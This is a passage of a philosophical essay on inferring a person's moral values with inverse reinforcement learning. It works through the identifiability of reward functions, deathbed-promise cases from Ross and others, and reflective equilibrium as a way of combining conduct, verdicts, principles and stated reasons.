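*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward function into a known part that is specific to each task and an unknown part that she brings to every task, such as her concern for her health or for moral and legal principles. An observer who controls the known part can measure a moral concern by varying the reward for acting against it. Suppose the observer knows only that having broken a promise is worth between −1 and 1 to her, relative to a neutral state. If she refuses to break it for a reward of 0.5 but agrees for 0.75, its value is between −0.75 and −0.5.

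A machine that can't choose the tasks may never identify the person's reward function, since the same task might keep recurring. But Amin and colleagues prove that it can learn to act acceptably if the person shows it what to do after each serious mistake. With d states and a tolerated loss of ε, it makes at most a constant times d² log(d/ε) such mistakes.

### The ambiguity that remains

Even an observer who can choose any environment can't detect a change that adds a constant to every state's reward or multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. When the known task reward fixes the unit, only the added constant remains ambiguous, and Amin and colleagues call it "merely representational and of no real consequence".

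That is reasonable for predicting conduct, but for moral theories it assumes Dreier's view that theories with the same verdicts are never rivals. The result also depends on attaching rewards only to states. Ana's reward is for each week of trust, while the shaped version assigns reward only when trust is gained or lost. Amin and Singh's method would keep the two apart, but only because the shaped version was never a candidate, since it depends on both the old state and the new one.

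### A promise to a dying neighbour

Choosing the environment does help with another of Ana's ambiguities. She keeps 80 per cent of her ordinary promises, which could be because she values keeping them or because she values what follows. Suppose she promises a dying neighbour that she will say a few words at her grave, which is as much trouble as keeping an ordinary promise. Nobody else knows about the promise, and nobody will see whether she keeps it. Keeping and breaking it therefore lead to the same next state. In the formula from Cao and colleagues, the value of what follows cancels out, leaving

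f(keep) − f(break) = log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that she keeps the promise and λ is still 1. The reward functions that agreed about ordinary promises now make different predictions.

| Value of what follows from keeping an ordinary promise, compared with breaking it | Immediate advantage of keeping it | Ordinary promises kept | Deathbed promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.386 | 80% | 80% |
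| 2 more | −0.414 | 80% | 40% |
| 1.54 more | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 less | 2.286 | 80% | 91% |

If Ana values promises in themselves, she keeps 80 per cent of deathbed promises too. If she keeps promises only for their effects and finds it a slight burden, she keeps about 40 per cent. A kept promise is therefore twice as likely on the first hypothesis. If she kept eight out of ten, that would favour the first hypothesis by nearly 30 to 1.

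This inference assumes that the immediate reward for keeping a promise is the same at a graveside as on an ordinary Saturday. But a reward function can assign a separate number to each state, in which case we could learn nothing about Ana's Saturday promises from what she does at the grave. To draw the inference, we have to judge that the two promises are alike in the ways that matter.

*Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman, 2020) recounts a similar case that W. D. Ross used against utilitarianism. A man promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's property to a particular person, who knows nothing about the promise. Someone else would make better use of the property. The effects count slightly against keeping the promise, so anyone who thinks the man must keep it seems to care about more than effects. Ross denied that the utilitarian answer reflected "the way in which honest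 men actually would consider it".

It takes care to remove every effect of breaking a promise. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, a chapter of a 1939 book, Ross goes through the effects listed by his critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge: the other person loses the promised benefit and is disappointed, the promiser's reputation suffers, and people's general confidence in promises weakens. Ross doubted that a single breach usually does much to weaken confidence. He thought that Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 had strengthened impartial observers' belief in keeping treaties.

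The questioner also has to specify what the person promised. Pickard-Cambridge imagined a musician who promises to put a new string on a sick friend's violin by five o'clock. At a quarter to five, the friend is clearly dying. Ross agreed that the musician no longer has to replace the string, because the musician and his friend had both assumed that the friend would be well enough to play. If the musician didn't replace it, an observer who knew only his words would count that as a broken promise and might conclude that he cares only about consequences.

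### Comparing histories

We can also ask people to compare outcomes that they could never choose between. Ana can't choose whether her friend forgives her, so her conduct left open whether the concert is worth 3 to her either way, or 13 if her friend forgives her and −7 if not. If we ask her to compare the two outcomes, she should be indifferent in the first case and strongly prefer forgiveness in the second.

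*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain ambiguous about a reward function after unlimited comparisons between pairs of histories. In the noisy versions of these comparisons, people make more mistakes when the two histories are closer in value, following the Boltzmann model.

| Data | What stays ambiguous |
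|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of history of any length | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and rewards for events that can't be reached |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete histories | The same, plus the scale of the rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible events, the scale and, in some environments, the relative sizes of the rewards |

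Random errors are informative in comparisons, as they are in conduct, so noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. The first three kinds of data resolve the ambiguity about redistribution, except for rewards for events that can't occur or be reached. That ambiguity made reward functions inferred from conduct so unreliable in new environments. Comparisons should therefore transfer better, as long as the new environment doesn't allow events that were impossible in the old one.

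Comparing short stretches of time can even distinguish Ana's two reward functions for trust. Suppose she chooses between a week in which her friend continues to trust her and a stretch in which nothing happens. If each week of trust is worth 1, she prefers the week of trust 73 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward function, continued trust is worth 0, so she prefers that week only half the time.

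But she would have to judge the week without considering what it might lead to, and people may not compare histories that way. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that what we can identify depends on how we assume people make these comparisons. It cites Knox and colleagues, who found that rewards are easier to identify if people compare histories by regret, meaning how far the choices fell short of the best available, than if they compare them by total reward.

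We may not need many histories if we already know which features matter. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen histories can be enough in the best case. The Moral Machine model had 18 features, so 19 histories might be enough. In ethics, though, people often disagree about which features matter.

### Principles, reasons and irrelevant differences

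Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other doesn't. But within a single environment, most of the sources they study have similar ambiguities, whereas moral inquiry can use judgments of quite different kinds.

People judge general principles as well as cases. John Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, thought we have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", from those about particular situations to abstract conditions on any moral view. Someone may be more certain that promises bind her even when nobody is watching than she is about any particular promise. Standard IRL cannot treat that conviction as data, although a designer could build it in as an assumption.

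People also judge that some differences between cases are irrelevant. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a promise, including whether it was in writing and whether the promiser made it on a Tuesday. A reward function that treats every combination separately needs 1,024 values for breaking a promise. If Ana judges that seven of the facts never matter, the function needs only eight values, and what we learn about one combination applies to 127 others. IRL designers make similar judgments when they choose features, but the algorithm then keeps those features fixed, while people engaged in moral inquiry can still dispute which facts matter.

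We can also discount a moral verdict when we judge that it depends on something morally irrelevant. Many people think it is worse to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley towards someone. Peter Singer suggests that we evolved to react strongly to killing at close quarters. He thinks it doesn't matter morally that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other was not, so we should give the reaction less weight.

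The reasons people give for their actions are further evidence. If Ana sincerely says that she went to the grave because she had promised to, that helps to rule out concern for her reputation as her motive. Some engineers now collect such statements. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) infers reward functions from people's comparisons and their reasons for them. Those reasons help to find the right reward function, but the function itself still contains only numbers.

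### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls proposed a method for using all these judgments together, called reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we start with judgments we made when we were well informed, calm and had nothing to gain, then look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise one or the other, and continue until they agree.

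In narrow reflective equilibrium, we fit principles to our initial judgments and make only minor corrections, much as we might fit a reward function to noisy verdicts. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and Daniels preferred, we also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about things like personal identity and psychology, and any judgment may then turn out to be mistaken.

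Suppose Ana believes that she must keep a promise to her neighbour, who has since died. She also believes that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and that breaking this promise would make nobody worse off. These beliefs can't all be true. She could give up her verdict or her principle, or she could decide that people can be made worse off by what happens after their death.

Daniels thought a background theory should have some support that doesn't come from the judgments it helps explain. Ana's belief in harm after death gives her further reason to accept her principle if she already held that belief because she thinks slander can harm the dead, but not if she holds it only because it would justify her verdict about the promise.

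The method also requires Ana to decide which of her own judgments are errors. In IRL, the behavioural model specifies which actions are errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer that model from conduct alone. Ana can use further judgments, such as her belief that she is unfair when angry, but an observer would still have to decide whether to trust them.

Critics complain that reflective equilibrium is too vague, or that it is compatible with any way of arguing and so recommends nothing. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer the charge of vagueness with a formal model containing a person's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. T. M. Scanlon answers the charge that the method recommends nothing by pointing out that its users may not exclude any class of considered judgments in advance. Someone who inferred moral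 principles only from conduct, or only from verdicts about cases, would break that rule.

### How reliable are these judgments?

Extra kinds of evidence help less if they are unreliable. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that we can use such findings to correct our judgments. That is easier when we know the direction of a bias than when changing the order of cases changes our answer and we can't tell which answer is better.

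People's theories can also influence their verdicts. Ross asked whether someone should keep a promise that would do 1,000 units of good if breaking it would do 1,001. Thomas Carson objected that nobody can judge consequences so precisely. If the difference is small, it is hard to be sure that breaking the promise does more good, and if it is large, even Ross might break it. Liberman warns that reactions to such abstract cases may simply reflect what people already believe about morality. Singer adds that a committed utilitarian will reject the verdict rather than the theory.

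Cases that isolate one consideration are often so strange that we have little experience of judging them. Páll Árdal thought deathbed promises too unusual to reveal much about ordinary ones. Alastair Norcross imagines John, who promised his dying grandfather that he would return a stolen statue to an abandoned temple. On the way, a merchant offers to buy it, and selling it would do more good than returning it. Norcross accepts that we may think John should return the statue, but suggests that we are really admiring his character, since someone properly committed to keeping promises would find it hard to break this one.

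Ana might keep 80 per cent of her deathbed promises out of a habit she formed because keeping promises usually has good effects. Her conduct would look the same as that of someone who values keeping promises for its own sake. We could ask her whether she would want to lose the habit in cases where it does no good, but that evidence would come from her judgment rather than her conduct.

The evidence is also finite, whereas Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons. People rarely make many deathbed promises, and asking Ana about the same one repeatedly doesn't provide independent answers. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle that might fit a person's judgments.

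People who reflect carefully can still disagree. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria, depending on her initial judgments and the course of her reflection. Scanlon recommends tracing a disagreement back to the step where two people diverged and asking whose decision was better. He thinks that if both decisions seem sound, both views may be equally justified. Reflection may also change a person's principles, which is a problem for anyone trying to discover the ones she already holds. IRL usually assumes that the reward function stays the same while the observer collects data.

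### Can rival theories fit the new evidence too?

*Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) considers whether judgments about things other than right and wrong could decide between theories that agree about which acts are right. For example, one theory might give more plausible verdicts about which outcomes or characters are good. Baumann suggests a sceptic could reply that judgments about right and wrong might deserve more weight because they are firmer or because they guide action. The sceptic could also reply that each theory might match an equally important share of the other judgments.

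Simplicity and similar virtues might also favour one theory, but some philosophers deny that a theory's simplicity is evidence of its truth. Rival theories may have different virtues, with no agreed way to weigh them. Baumann leaves open whether such virtues could settle the choice between theories.

Judgments about reasons are harder for a rival theory to accommodate than verdicts about acts. Suppose Ana says that she must visit the grave because she promised to, and that the effects are irrelevant. A utilitarian can explain why she says this, because people who think this way keep their promises more reliably, which is useful. But the utilitarian must also hold that she is wrong about the reason. An observer who treats her statement only as behaviour doesn't have to decide whether she is right, but Ana does. If she still trusts her judgment after hearing the utilitarian's explanation, she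 has a reason to reject utilitarianism that she couldn't get from her verdicts about acts alone.
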